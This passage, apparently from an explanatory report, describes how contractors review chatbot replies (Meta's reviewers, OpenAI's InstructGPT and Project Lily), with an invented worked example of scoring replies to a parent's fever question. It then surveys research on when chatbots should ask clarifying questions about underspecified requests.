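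Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data and limits what contractors see. But it also said that contractors on personalisation projects may view some personal information, in line with its privacy policy. Reviewers on these projects can't judge whether a reply suits a particular person without knowing something about them. Some of what the workers described was therefore part of the job and not a leak.

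The accounts of four anonymous workers can't establish how common such details were across Meta's chats, and the figure of more than half comes from one worker. But the basic complaint is older than chatbots. Smith recalls that in 2019 journalists reported on contractors for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft who listened to recordings from voice assistants and games consoles, including some recordings that were very private or of children.

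### Hiring the reviewers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a website for freelance work. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time. They chose the reviewers who produced the training data with a screening test that had four parts:

| What the test examined | How the researchers assessed it |
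|---|---|
| Recognising sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material | Agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a rough pass mark of 75% |
| Ranking several answers to a customer's prompt | Agreement with the researchers' rankings, again with a rough pass mark of 75% |
| Writing answers to sensitive prompts that needed tact | The researchers' ratings, with a rough pass mark of 6 out of 7 |
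| Knowledge of different groups | The candidates' own account of the topics and cultures for which they could recognise sensitive speech |

OpenAI included the last part because the law did not allow it to pick contractors by demographic group. The researchers wanted a team that could recognise offence against many kinds of people, so they asked candidates what they felt able to judge. They made the final choice by their own judgement, without seeing candidates' names.

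Two of the four parts rewarded agreement with the researchers. This is a sensible way to find careful people, but it also excludes careful people whose judgments differ from the researchers'. A candidate who ranked answers by how quickly a parent could act on them might have failed if the researchers had ranked them by how cautious they were. So the reviewers later agreed with OpenAI's view of a good answer partly because of how OpenAI chose them.

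None of the four parts tested medical or other professional knowledge. The researchers generally told reviewers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This avoids bad judgements, but difficult questions can drop out of the data, which is one reason companies now also hire domain experts.

Large developers still find many reviewers through other companies. For Project Lily, the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles finds some of the workers and Mercor handles the payments. One contractor told Cox that the work pays more than $50 an hour. The Insider adds that this person lives in North America and that the rate is well above the average for comparable content moderation. One worker's rate is weak evidence of what reviewers earn elsewhere. In an anonymous survey of the InstructGPT reviewers, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that their pay was fair, but unhappy workers may be less likely to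 answer their employer's survey.

The same supplier can provide different kinds of work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who answered an advertisement from Outlier for a job asking AI systems questions and judging whether the replies were correct, concise and suitable. He would have known what each question meant, while Outlier's workers on the Meta projects had to work that out from strangers' conversations. AlgorithmWatch estimates that hundreds of thousands of people now do some form of this training work.

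Each extra company in the chain is also another place where information can leak. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach involving the firm, although the breach was unrelated to Project Lily.

### Whose reading the model learns

When a prompt leaves something out, reviewers fill the gap from their own experience. The InstructGPT survey gives some idea of whose experience that was:

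| Characteristic | Share of the 19 reviewers who replied |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and about 5% from each of seven other countries |
| Age | 74% under 35, and nobody over 64 |
| Education | 89% with a university degree |
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% non-binary or other |

Ouyang and colleagues described their reviewers as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Only about half the team answered a demographic survey, so each person accounts for around 5% of the result. Even so, the group was clearly younger and better educated than the general public. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

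Reviewers with different experiences could easily read the parent's message differently. The medicine that Americans call acetaminophen is called paracetamol in Britain and much of Asia, so a reviewer may mark down a correct reply because the drug name is unfamiliar. Someone who lives an hour from the nearest clinic may find "call your doctor" less helpful than someone who lives next door to one. A 25-year-old reviewer with no children may not wonder about the boy's age. The researchers didn't ask whether the reviewers were parents, and the survey can't show whether any of these differences affected their choices.

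The researchers checked whether the model had learned only its own reviewers' tastes. They divided the reviewers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of people they had not learned from, compared with 72.4% for people they had. A second group of reviewers, whom OpenAI hired only for testing and without the screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original reviewers did. These results suggest that the model hadn't just picked up the quirks of a few individuals. But the second group came from the same suppliers as the first, so we can't tell from their choices whether people from very different backgrounds would have agreed.

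The data reflected the outlook of OpenAI's customers as well as that of the reviewers, because the customers decided what the prompts were about. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. A customer's interests can also differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people talking for as long as possible. The reviewers usually couldn't see where an answer would be used, so they couldn't distinguish the customer's interests from the users'.

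Hiring a wider range of people would help only if the company also recorded their disagreements. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues gave most comparisons to only one contractor each. The person who happened to receive the task could therefore determine whether a cautious or a confident reply to the parent won, and nobody would learn that another reviewer would have chosen differently. They suggested having several people judge the same prompt, and giving more weight to members of a minority group when an answer particularly affects that group.

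They also suggested that models could adapt to the preferences of different communities. This might work for matters of taste, such as how formal a reply should be, but it would work much less well for questions such as the dose of a medicine. Someone would also still have to decide which communities count and what to do when a model built for one community affects people outside it.

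## Working out what the user wanted and scoring the answers

A reviewer has to work out what the user wanted and then judge how well each reply provides it. Reporting on Project Lily shows in unusual detail how a large developer organises this work. Cox reported on the project in September 2026, relying on leaked documents and real prompts, and other outlets have since described different parts of the procedure.

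### One task in Project Lily

The fullest account of the steps is in French, in Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*. The reviewer:

1. picks a task from a dashboard;
2. reads the prompt, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user;
3. writes one sentence on what the user is trying to get;
4. compares four replies from ChatGPT;
5. notes at least three points that fit or break the behaviour OpenAI wants;
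6. scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve);
7. justifies the choice in writing.

IBTimes Australia's shorter account says only that reviewers rate "multiple versions" of a reply. The Italian site Punto Informatico lists the same steps as Clubic in nearly the same words, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Clubic puts the project at about a hundred contractors, while Cox wrote of hundreds.

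OpenAI's reported replies to Cox addressed privacy but not scoring. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, argues that European law obliged the company to tell users about such reviews when it collected their chats. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, reports that two users filed a proposed class action. According to The Insider, the leaked material does not name the model that OpenAI is training in this way.

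The wording of the scale affects what a score means. A 7 goes to a reply that the reviewer finds hard to improve, so the score depends partly on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who doesn't know that a young baby with a fever needs a doctor won't notice that a reply leaves out this warning, and may give it full marks.

Having to name at least three points makes it harder for reviewers to score on a general impression, but it may push them to look for trivial faults in a good reply. Lambert's instructions didn't ask reviewers to summarise the user's intent or give reasons.

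### Style targets and accuracy

Project Lily's reviewers score replies against targets OpenAI has set, whereas Lambert's followed their own preferences. In the documents Cox saw, the aims were to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear) and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Tom's Hardware adds that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and whether it overuses emojis, "AI-speak" or a patronising tone. IBTimes Australia also mentions restrained, professional language.

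The rule about human experience is fairly easy to apply. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", which describes something the system did, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like", because it has never cooked a meal or had a sick child. A reply to the parent could acknowledge that a fever is worrying but could not begin "As a mother of two, I've been there".

Flattery is harder to judge. "It's sensible to check before giving him anything" might reassure one parent and sound ingratiating to another. To judge it consistently, reviewers need examples that don't change often. One contractor complained that Project Lily's guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. The same person called the work "very rote", which suggests that keeping up with the rules is harder than thinking about each reply.

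OpenAI has not published how much style should count relative to substance. Suppose the most useful reply to the parent contains a thermometer emoji and a compliment. It may still get the highest score if the reviewer takes off one point for these, but a plainer reply with worse advice could score higher if the reviewer takes off three.

People also disagree about what counts as style. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec, it cut back passages on loving humanity and being curious, and described the change as deleting style guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that these passages were more than stylistic preferences. Published accounts of Project Lily don't connect its targets to the Model Spec, so the project's reviewers may be working from different definitions of style.

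The accounts differ on how far reviewers check facts. Tom's Hardware says the project does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team does. Clubic reports that reviewers take extra care with unsourced medical, legal or financial replies. Both could be right, because a reviewer can see that a dose has no source without knowing whether it is correct.

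However, checking for sources is a weak test of medical advice. A reply that gives the wrong dose and links to a respectable hospital could pass if the reviewer doesn't open the link, while a reply that gives the correct dose without a link could lose points. This may not matter much if another team checks the medical content, but if nobody does, a polite, well-organised reply with a dangerous mistake could get a 6.

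### Four replies to the fever question

Here is how the procedure might work for "What should I give my son for a fever?" The replies, the reviewer's summary and all the scores are invented. The reviewer has no information about the family beyond the message, and writes:

"A parent wants to know what they can safely give a child with a fever, and hasn't said how old he is."

The reviewer then scores the four replies:

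| Reply | Invented score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **A** names a common fever medicine, gives instructions for an adult and adds that the parent should read the packet. | 3 | It is direct and easy to follow, but it assumes an age the parent didn't give. The packet might prevent a mistake, if the parent reads it. |
| **B** suggests drinks and rest, explains that the dose depends on age, says that a young baby with a fever needs a doctor, and asks how old the boy is. | 6 | The parent can use the advice immediately, and it is safe at any age. It asks for the missing fact. The warning about babies should come first. |
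| **C** explains at length what causes fevers, how thermometers work and which medicines suit each age group. | 4 | It is accurate and contains the right advice, but a worried parent would have to search for it. |
| **D** says that it cannot give medical advice and recommends seeing a doctor. | 2 | It avoids bad advice but gives the parent nothing to do now and no way to tell how urgent the problem is. |

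The reviewer might write in the justification that B is best because it gives the parent something safe to do while finding out the fact the dose depends on.

Another careful reviewer could score some of these answers differently. Following instructions meant for adults could harm a baby, so A might deserve a 1. A reviewer following the InstructGPT evaluation guidelines, which favored the safer answer on medical matters, would probably put D above A. The reviewer in this example ranked A higher because the medicine might be suitable and the packet would give the right dose for a child. Guidelines would need to specify whether those reasons justify the higher ranking.

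### When the reviewer pictures a different son

The word "son" does not rule out a man of thirty. Suppose the reviewer has grown-up children and writes instead: "A parent wants to know what their adult son can take for a fever." The replies are the same, but most of the invented scores change:

| Reply | Child of unknown age | Adult son |
|---|---|---|
| A: adult instructions | 3 | 6 |
| B: general advice and a question | 6 | 4 |
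| C: long lecture | 4 | 3 |
| D: refusal | 2 | 2 |

A now gives the parent what they asked for in a few lines. B asks a question that seems unnecessary and warns about babies for no apparent reason. Even more of C is irrelevant. D helps neither parent.

Four scores give six comparisons between pairs of replies. In this example, two of the six reverse, because A now beats both B and C. The comparison between A and B matters most for this question because it could teach a model whether to assume an age or ask for it.

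Each of the new scores is reasonable if the son is an adult. The mistake is in the summary, and it affects every comparison the reviewer makes. Scoring more replies to the same prompt would not help, because the reviewer would judge them against the same wrong reading.

The written summary at least makes this kind of mistake visible. Without it, a colleague checking the task would see a 6 for a reply with instructions for an adult and have to guess whether the reviewer misread the question, didn't know that children need different doses, or clicked the wrong number. With the summary, the colleague can see that the reviewer had an adult in mind, and can discard the scores or ask for new ones.

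Summarising first may also stop the replies from influencing how the reviewer reads the question. If a fluent reply assumes the son is an adult, a reviewer who reads it first may assume the same. According to Clubic, reviewers write the summary before they compare the replies. OpenAI has not published a test of whether this improves the scores, and a reviewer in a hurry could still look at the replies first.

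The summary has to be specific without adding facts the user didn't give. "The user wants information about fever" is so vague that it would make C, the lecture, look like the best reply. "The user wants the right dose for a ten-year-old" includes an age the parent never supplied, which would make B's question look pointless. The reviewer's first summary avoids both problems by recording what the parent wants and what the message leaves out. Whether a chatbot should ask for missing information or work around it is a separate decision.

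ChatGPT's memories of the user can change the scores too. If they included a newborn son, A would probably fall to 1, and B might lose a point for asking about something the parent had already told ChatGPT. But the parent might also have an older son, so the reviewer should not treat the memory as proof of which son is ill.

### What each form of feedback records

Project Lily collects scores and written criticism for the same replies. Other projects collect only one of these, or ask for something else. Each format would preserve a different part of the reviewer's judgement about the fever question:

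| Format | What it would record | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | B gets 6 and A gets 3. | The reasons, and whether another reviewer means the same thing by a 6 |
| Pairwise choice | B is better than A. | Whether either reply is good enough, and how much better B is, unless reviewers also mark the strength of their preference |
| Ranking | The order is B, C, A, D. | The size of the gaps, and whether even the best reply is acceptable |
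| Written critique | A assumes that the son is an adult. | An exact measure of how serious the fault is |
| Rewrite | A new version of A asks the boy's age. | Which changes mattered most, and what other good replies might look like |

A reviewer's ratings may not match their choices between replies. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the preferences implied by ratings with the choices people made when they saw two replies together. The two disagreed about 60% of the time, and the rate was similar when AI models did the judging. In some cases, people gave higher ratings to replies packed with information but chose the more accurate reply when comparing them directly. C, the long lecture, might therefore get a fairly good score on its own and still lose to a shorter reply.

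The format also affected which trained model looked better. Models trained on rankings beat those trained on ratings when evaluators compared replies, but not when they scored replies from 1 to 7. A company can therefore get a different result by changing the feedback format, even if the replies stay the same. These results do not show that only one format captures what users want.

Choosing between answers is often easier than rating them, but ranking several makes better use of the time a reviewer has spent reading the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked reviewers to rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

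Thirty-six pairs from one reviewer's ranking carry less information than 36 separate judgements. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they mixed all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, which means it learned its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together during training, but this could not correct for a reviewer who had misunderstood the prompt.

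Written feedback takes longer than a simple choice and can cost much more. Project Lily reportedly paid roughly $50 an hour. At that rate, written feedback that took 15 minutes would cost $12.50 in pay, while a choice that took two minutes would cost about $1.70. These times are assumptions, but they show why a company might collect several simple choices for the price of one detailed review.

Requiring written reasons also tempts reviewers to let a chatbot write them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that several contractors hired to review ChatGPT prompts had lost their jobs after using AI tools. A generated explanation can sound convincing without reflecting anything the reviewer thought, and the company would then be paying extra for a model's reasons.

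Preferences can be much easier to interpret when reviewers give their real reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released an OpenAI dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the replies, to show why a crowd preferred one reply as well as which one it preferred. Scores based on these criteria helped predict how people outside the sample would rank replies, which suggests that the stated reasons had some connection to people's actual choices. For the fever question, such criteria could show whether reviewers preferred B because it asked the boy's age or only because it was shorter than C.

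Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA, the chip company, collected written feedback and rewrites in *HelpSteer3*, a public dataset. For roughly 40,000 examples, annotators wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on how helpful the replies were. For a smaller set of about 14,000, they also edited the reply in response to the comments. Another part of the dataset contains more than 40,000 preference comparisons.

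The researchers used the comments and edits to train separate models to criticise and revise replies. One model writes a draft, another writes feedback on it, and a third edits the draft accordingly. If the first model produced reply A, the second could point out that the boy's age was missing, and the third could add a question. If a model were given only a preference for B over A, it could learn that B was better but not why.

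The system used 70-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama 3 family and produced many drafts and edits for each prompt. In March 2025 it scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user prompts, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. This suggests that written feedback can improve open-ended answers, which are harder to check automatically than mathematics or code. But an AI model grades Arena Hard, so the score doesn't directly measure whether users found the revised answers more helpful. Each answer also takes more computing power because of the extra drafts and edits.

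Editing can also hide a guess about what a question like the parent's means. An editor who assumes that the son is an adult may make A clearer and more polite but leave in the instructions for adults. The model would then be trained to imitate the revised reply, though nothing in it shows that the editor guessed the son's age.

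## Questions with more than one meaning: answer, assume or ask

A reviewer who notices that a question leaves something out still has to decide what a good reply should do about it. For example, the answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. A chatbot can:

- **pick one reading silently**, and reply that coffee is fine in moderation;
- **state an assumption and answer**, by beginning "If you're a healthy adult...";
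- **cover several readings**, with separate advice for people who are pregnant, sleep badly or have a heart condition;
- **ask** whether the user has a health problem or a particular worry.

A chatbot can also combine these approaches, as in the best reply to the fever question, which included safe general advice and a question about the boy's age.

Questions like this are common. For *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues had a language model classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labelled more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that they lacked important information and were difficult to answer well without it. One user wanted places to park near 72nd Street, and another wondered why a friend barely talked to them any more. The share is approximate,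 because the researchers tested the classifier on artificial queries but not against human judgements, and they give the figure as over 25% in their conclusion. Many OpenAssistant users had experience of writing prompts, so the researchers expected novices to leave out more.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth 0, and a clarifying question subtracts c for the time and patience it takes. Let p be the probability that the user meant the most likely reading. Answering straight away is worth p on average. Asking first is worth 1 − c, because the user's reply makes the meaning clear and the chatbot then answers correctly. Asking is therefore better when 1 − p, the chance of guessing wrong, is greater than c.

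With c = 0.15, asking is worth 0.85, so the chatbot should ask if the most likely reading has a probability of 0.6 and answer if it has a probability of 0.9.

This rule assumes that a wrong answer is harmless and final, and that there are only two choices. The table uses invented values to show what happens when these assumptions change. Asking is worth 0.85 in every row.

| Situation | Value of answering now | Better choice |
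|---|---|---|
| The likeliest reading has a probability of 0.6. | 0.60 | Ask |
| The likeliest reading has a probability of 0.9. | 0.90 | Answer |
| The probability is 0.9, but a wrong answer does harm and is worth −4. | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.50 | Ask |
| The probability is 0.6, but the chatbot states its assumption. A user it has misread can correct it and still get 0.7. | 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88 | State the assumption and answer |
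| Two readings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35. A reply that covers both costs the user 0.05 in extra reading. | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | Cover both |

The harm from a wrong guess matters more when a chatbot can act as well as write. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), a user tells an agent, a system that can use tools such as email or payments, to "handle" some requests, and it pays the overdue tickets. The user might have wanted it to reject them or just list them. Because a payment is hard to undo, the agent should ask first, even if paying is the most likely meaning.

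She and her colleagues also point out that a request can be underspecified in one conversation and clear in another, because earlier messages may supply the missing fact. The value of p therefore depends on everything the chatbot is given.

The rule also assumes that one question will settle everything, so it doesn't help a chatbot choose between questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more general formula from decision theory:

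value of a question = expected value of the best result after the user's reply − value of the best result available now

In the simple case above, this is 1 − (value of answering now), or 1 − p, which the chatbot compares with c. The formula also applies when many details are missing. If a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast, the chatbot could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Asking about a detail has no value if no reply would change the result, even when the chatbot is very uncertain about that detail.

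### Why ordinary feedback rewards guessing

Chatbots often answer when this rule would have them ask, and the way companies collect feedback may be partly responsible. In an ordinary preference comparison, the reviewer judges only the next reply. A direct answer looks complete even if it is based on a wrong guess, and the reviewer never sees the later answer that a clarifying question would improve.

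Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give an example from programming. A simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words and other units. One reply supplied code that also put the text into lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's requirements before writing anything. The first conversation ended with faulty code, and the second with code that passed every test. Yet an AI judge that scored only immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply. A human reviewer who sees a single turn has the same limited view as that judge.

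Besides misjudging what users want, reviewers may have different tastes from them. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that reviewers like longer, more detailed replies than users do. A user who just wants a film for the evening may find a reply that covers every possibility tedious, even if a reviewer considers it thorough. The researchers also suspect that training data contain too many clear questions, which need no clarification. InstructGPT's reviewers, for instance, skipped the least clear prompts.

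To see how much harm guessing does, Herlihy and colleagues first classified GPT-4's replies to the OpenAssistant queries and to artificial requests for films, gifts and plants. GPT-4 answered directly far more often than it hedged or asked a question, even when critical information was missing. It hedged or asked somewhat more often as the gaps grew.

They then ran a two-turn experiment with film recommendations. Each simulated user had up to four requirements, such as a type of film, but mentioned only some of them. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met. Asking up to three questions scored zero on the first turn because the chatbot had not yet recommended a film. By the second turn, asking scored much higher than answering at once, especially when the user had mentioned no more than one requirement. Covering several possibilities scored lower than answering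 directly because the list included more unsuitable films. First replies were also shortest on average when the chatbot asked clarifying questions.

GPT-4 could already identify missing information and write questions about it, and changing its instructions was enough to make it do so more often. When the researchers told it to ask about important missing facts and otherwise answer, its recommendations improved for the least specific requests. A vaguer instruction to consider whether it had enough information changed its behaviour very little. But when a request was very unclear, the more effective instruction often led GPT-4 to ask too many questions (more than three).

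These experiments show that GPT-4 could have done better by asking, at least with simulated users who always replied. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that single-turn feedback caused it to guess, but they did not compare models trained with different kinds of feedback, so the experiments don't establish this.

### How newer research agents behave

Some newer systems still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues tested deep research agents, which search for sources repeatedly and write a long report with citations. A wrong guess about what the user meant can waste much of their time, because they may discover it only after waiting for the report and reading it.

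The research team began with real questions from three junior researchers, who rewrote them until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question added information. The first question left out limits such as a period or place in 45% of those cases, technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and scored the agents' reports against the complete originals.

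These are the results for one of the tests, ResearchQA, after the researchers had removed every kind of detail that applied:

| Agent | Score with the complete question | Score with the vague question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
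| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two tests, scores fell by 26% to 53%. On one of them, DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu's responses included a stated assumption more often, about half the time, but almost never a clarifying question.

The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so users would have had little warning that a report had answered the wrong question. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

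Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more marks than reports from agents that hadn't noticed the ambiguity. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the user's meaning was hardest to guess, so the assumptions themselves may not have caused the lower scores. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

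Scores fell partly because the agents lacked information that none of them could have guessed, so the fall doesn't measure bad judgement alone. DR Tulu's public version couldn't continue a conversation, which made asking less useful. The researchers ran GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, with their own set of tools. They didn't test commercial deep research products that hide their search steps, and those may ask more often.

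### Giving reviewers the missing context

One way to improve feedback is to tell reviewers what the user left out. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya and colleagues (2024) use a model to generate follow-up questions and answers that add context to a vague query. For the coffee question, which is their example, the added context might be "Are you pregnant?" and "Yes", or "Why do you ask?" and "I haven't been sleeping well."

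Knowing more about the user could change which reply a reviewer chooses, as with the fever question and the adult son. A reviewer who knows that the user is pregnant would probably prefer a reply that discusses pregnancy to a shorter one that calls coffee harmless in moderation.

Malaviya and colleagues argue that evaluators' judgments of replies to vague queries can be arbitrary when they have no context. They found that widely used test sets are full of such queries, which makes comparisons between chatbots less reliable. They also add context to study bias in default replies, which are those a chatbot gives when it has no information about the user. If a default reply about coffee suited healthy adults but not pregnant women, judging it in both contexts would reveal this.

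However, a generated context describes a possible user, and the real user may have been quite different. Context alone also doesn't teach a chatbot to ask clarifying questions. If reviewers know that the user is pregnant but the chatbot doesn't, they may reward the reply that happened to guess correctly. Reviewers need to see the rest of the conversation to judge whether a clarifying question helped.

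### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposes changing preference comparisons so that reviewers answer the chatbot's clarifying question and read its next reply before judging whether they got what they wanted. Several reviewers do this for the same prompt, each with their own interpretation of it, and the option that satisfies the most reviewers wins. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for asking unnecessary questions.

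Suppose three reviewers ask about "football" and each means a different sport. A chatbot that answers directly can satisfy only one of them, but one that first asks which sport they mean could satisfy all three, provided it knows the answers.

In the experiments, simulated users took the reviewers' place. The researchers used factual questions that people had typed into Google and for which earlier annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers. Each answer represented a user who wanted it. The researchers then trained three small models and measured their F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system finds more of the expected answers and gives fewer wrong ones:

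| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the answers its questions led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The second and third rows give the best evidence here about single-turn feedback. Both versions started from the same model and learned from the same candidate questions, but the researchers ranked those questions with a single-turn reward model for one version and by the answers they led to for the other. Ranking by answers scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher, which suggests that single-turn feedback is poor at identifying useful questions. The comparison is weaker evidence about why commercial chatbots guess, because both versions always asked a question and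 the single-turn reward model came from another project with different training data.

The method looks only one exchange ahead, but some tasks take more. Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B using simulated conversations, in which another model played the user for the few turns after each reply. The reward for a reply was the average score of these conversations. Each conversation gained points for completing the task and for engaging the user, as rated by an AI judge, and lost points for length. A clarifying question can therefore earn a higher reward than an immediate answer.

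On difficult mathematics problems, where the simulated user had the full problem, the original model got 11.0% right and the trained model got 16.5%. On programming tasks, the original model got 9.3% right and the trained model got 13.0%. Telling the original model to ask questions raised its scores to 12.5% in mathematics and 11.0% in programming. Training helped, but the trained model still failed most of these tasks.

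Pranav M R and colleagues made the reward easier to measure by hiding details they already knew. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had a model turn the rest into a natural request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user who had the full description, and then had to write its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

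When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When neither model could ask questions, the original recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. But this method requires a complete description of what the user wants, which developers rarely have when someone asks for advice.

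### The cost of asking too often

A chatbot can also ask too many questions. Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants, including one instructed to ask questions and one specially trained. A participant using the instructed assistant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", and one using the trained assistant said it had asked them to repeat information. Even so, people using the trained assistant finished 15.6% faster than those using the instructed one.

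A separate test shows the trade-off more clearly. It contained both ambiguous questions, for which the model should ask, and clear ones, for which it should answer:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM has a better average than GPT-4o, 62.6% against 55.5%, but that average gives equal weight to ambiguous and clear questions. If only 23% of questions were ambiguous, roughly the severely underspecified share in the OpenAssistant sample, GPT-4o would make the right choice about 77% of the time and CollabLLM about 68%. CollabLLM would do better only if more than about 38% of questions were ambiguous.

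This calculation treats unnecessary and missed questions as equally bad. Under the simple rule with c = 0.15, an unnecessary question loses 0.15, while guessing when p is 0.6 loses 0.25 compared with asking. With those values, GPT-4o and CollabLLM would lose almost the same amount per question, averaging 0.054 and 0.059 respectively. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong guess does, so a chatbot that gives medical advice should probably ask more often than one that recommends films.

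Some users will also leave without replying. If one in five does so and gets nothing, asking is worth 0.65 instead of 0.85, and the chatbot should answer whenever p is above 0.65.

Knowing when to ask may be harder than writing a good question. The Llama 2 system that Zhang and colleagues trained to decide when to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. A separate model trained to predict when to ask reached 59.0%, but using its decisions led to slightly worse answers. Spotting ambiguity isn't enough, because asking helps only if the chatbot can use the reply.

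The chatbot may not have a reliable estimate of p either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a pretrained model's probabilities tend to match how often it is right, but that they no longer do after RLHF. If so, training on human feedback may encourage a chatbot to guess and also make it worse at judging the risk of guessing wrong.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

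Simulated users make this kind of training practical, because a developer can't ask a person to continue every trial conversation. But simulated users often have information that real users lack. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user had the answer to its own question. The researchers rejected any of its replies that stated the answer, but a reply could still contain a hint. This may help explain why asking clarifying questions improved the results even for questions with only one meaning. With Llama 2, the score on these rose from 25.4 for direct answers to 38.3 with clarifying questions. The researchers' own explanation is that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the user's meaning is clear.

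Simulated users can also be too cooperative. Those in the film experiment answered every question truthfully, and Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users might leave or not know what they want.

Tests with people are more encouraging. In the writing study by Wu and colleagues, users of the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. This suggests that training with simulated users also helps with real ones. But the study required conversations to last at least eight turns, so it couldn't measure how many people would otherwise have given up after the first question.

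Pranav M R and colleagues tested this more directly. They showed 76 people a series of pictures and had them work with an assistant to recreate each one. Participants wrote the first request themselves and could stop answering questions whenever they liked, up to a limit of 15. Over 456 rounds, they compared the original assistant with the one trained on patient simulated users:

| Average per round | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
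|---|---|---|
| Questions the participant answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant produced closer matches with fewer questions, although both gains were small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. People also had to read and write more, because the questions and answers were longer.

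The researchers had also built an impatient simulated user, which stopped after a random number of questions regardless of how useful they were. Real participants, by contrast, answered fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have explained enough. The longer questions may also have tired them. Training with the impatient simulated user gave no clear benefit, even in tests with the same kind of user. With a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained on patient users.

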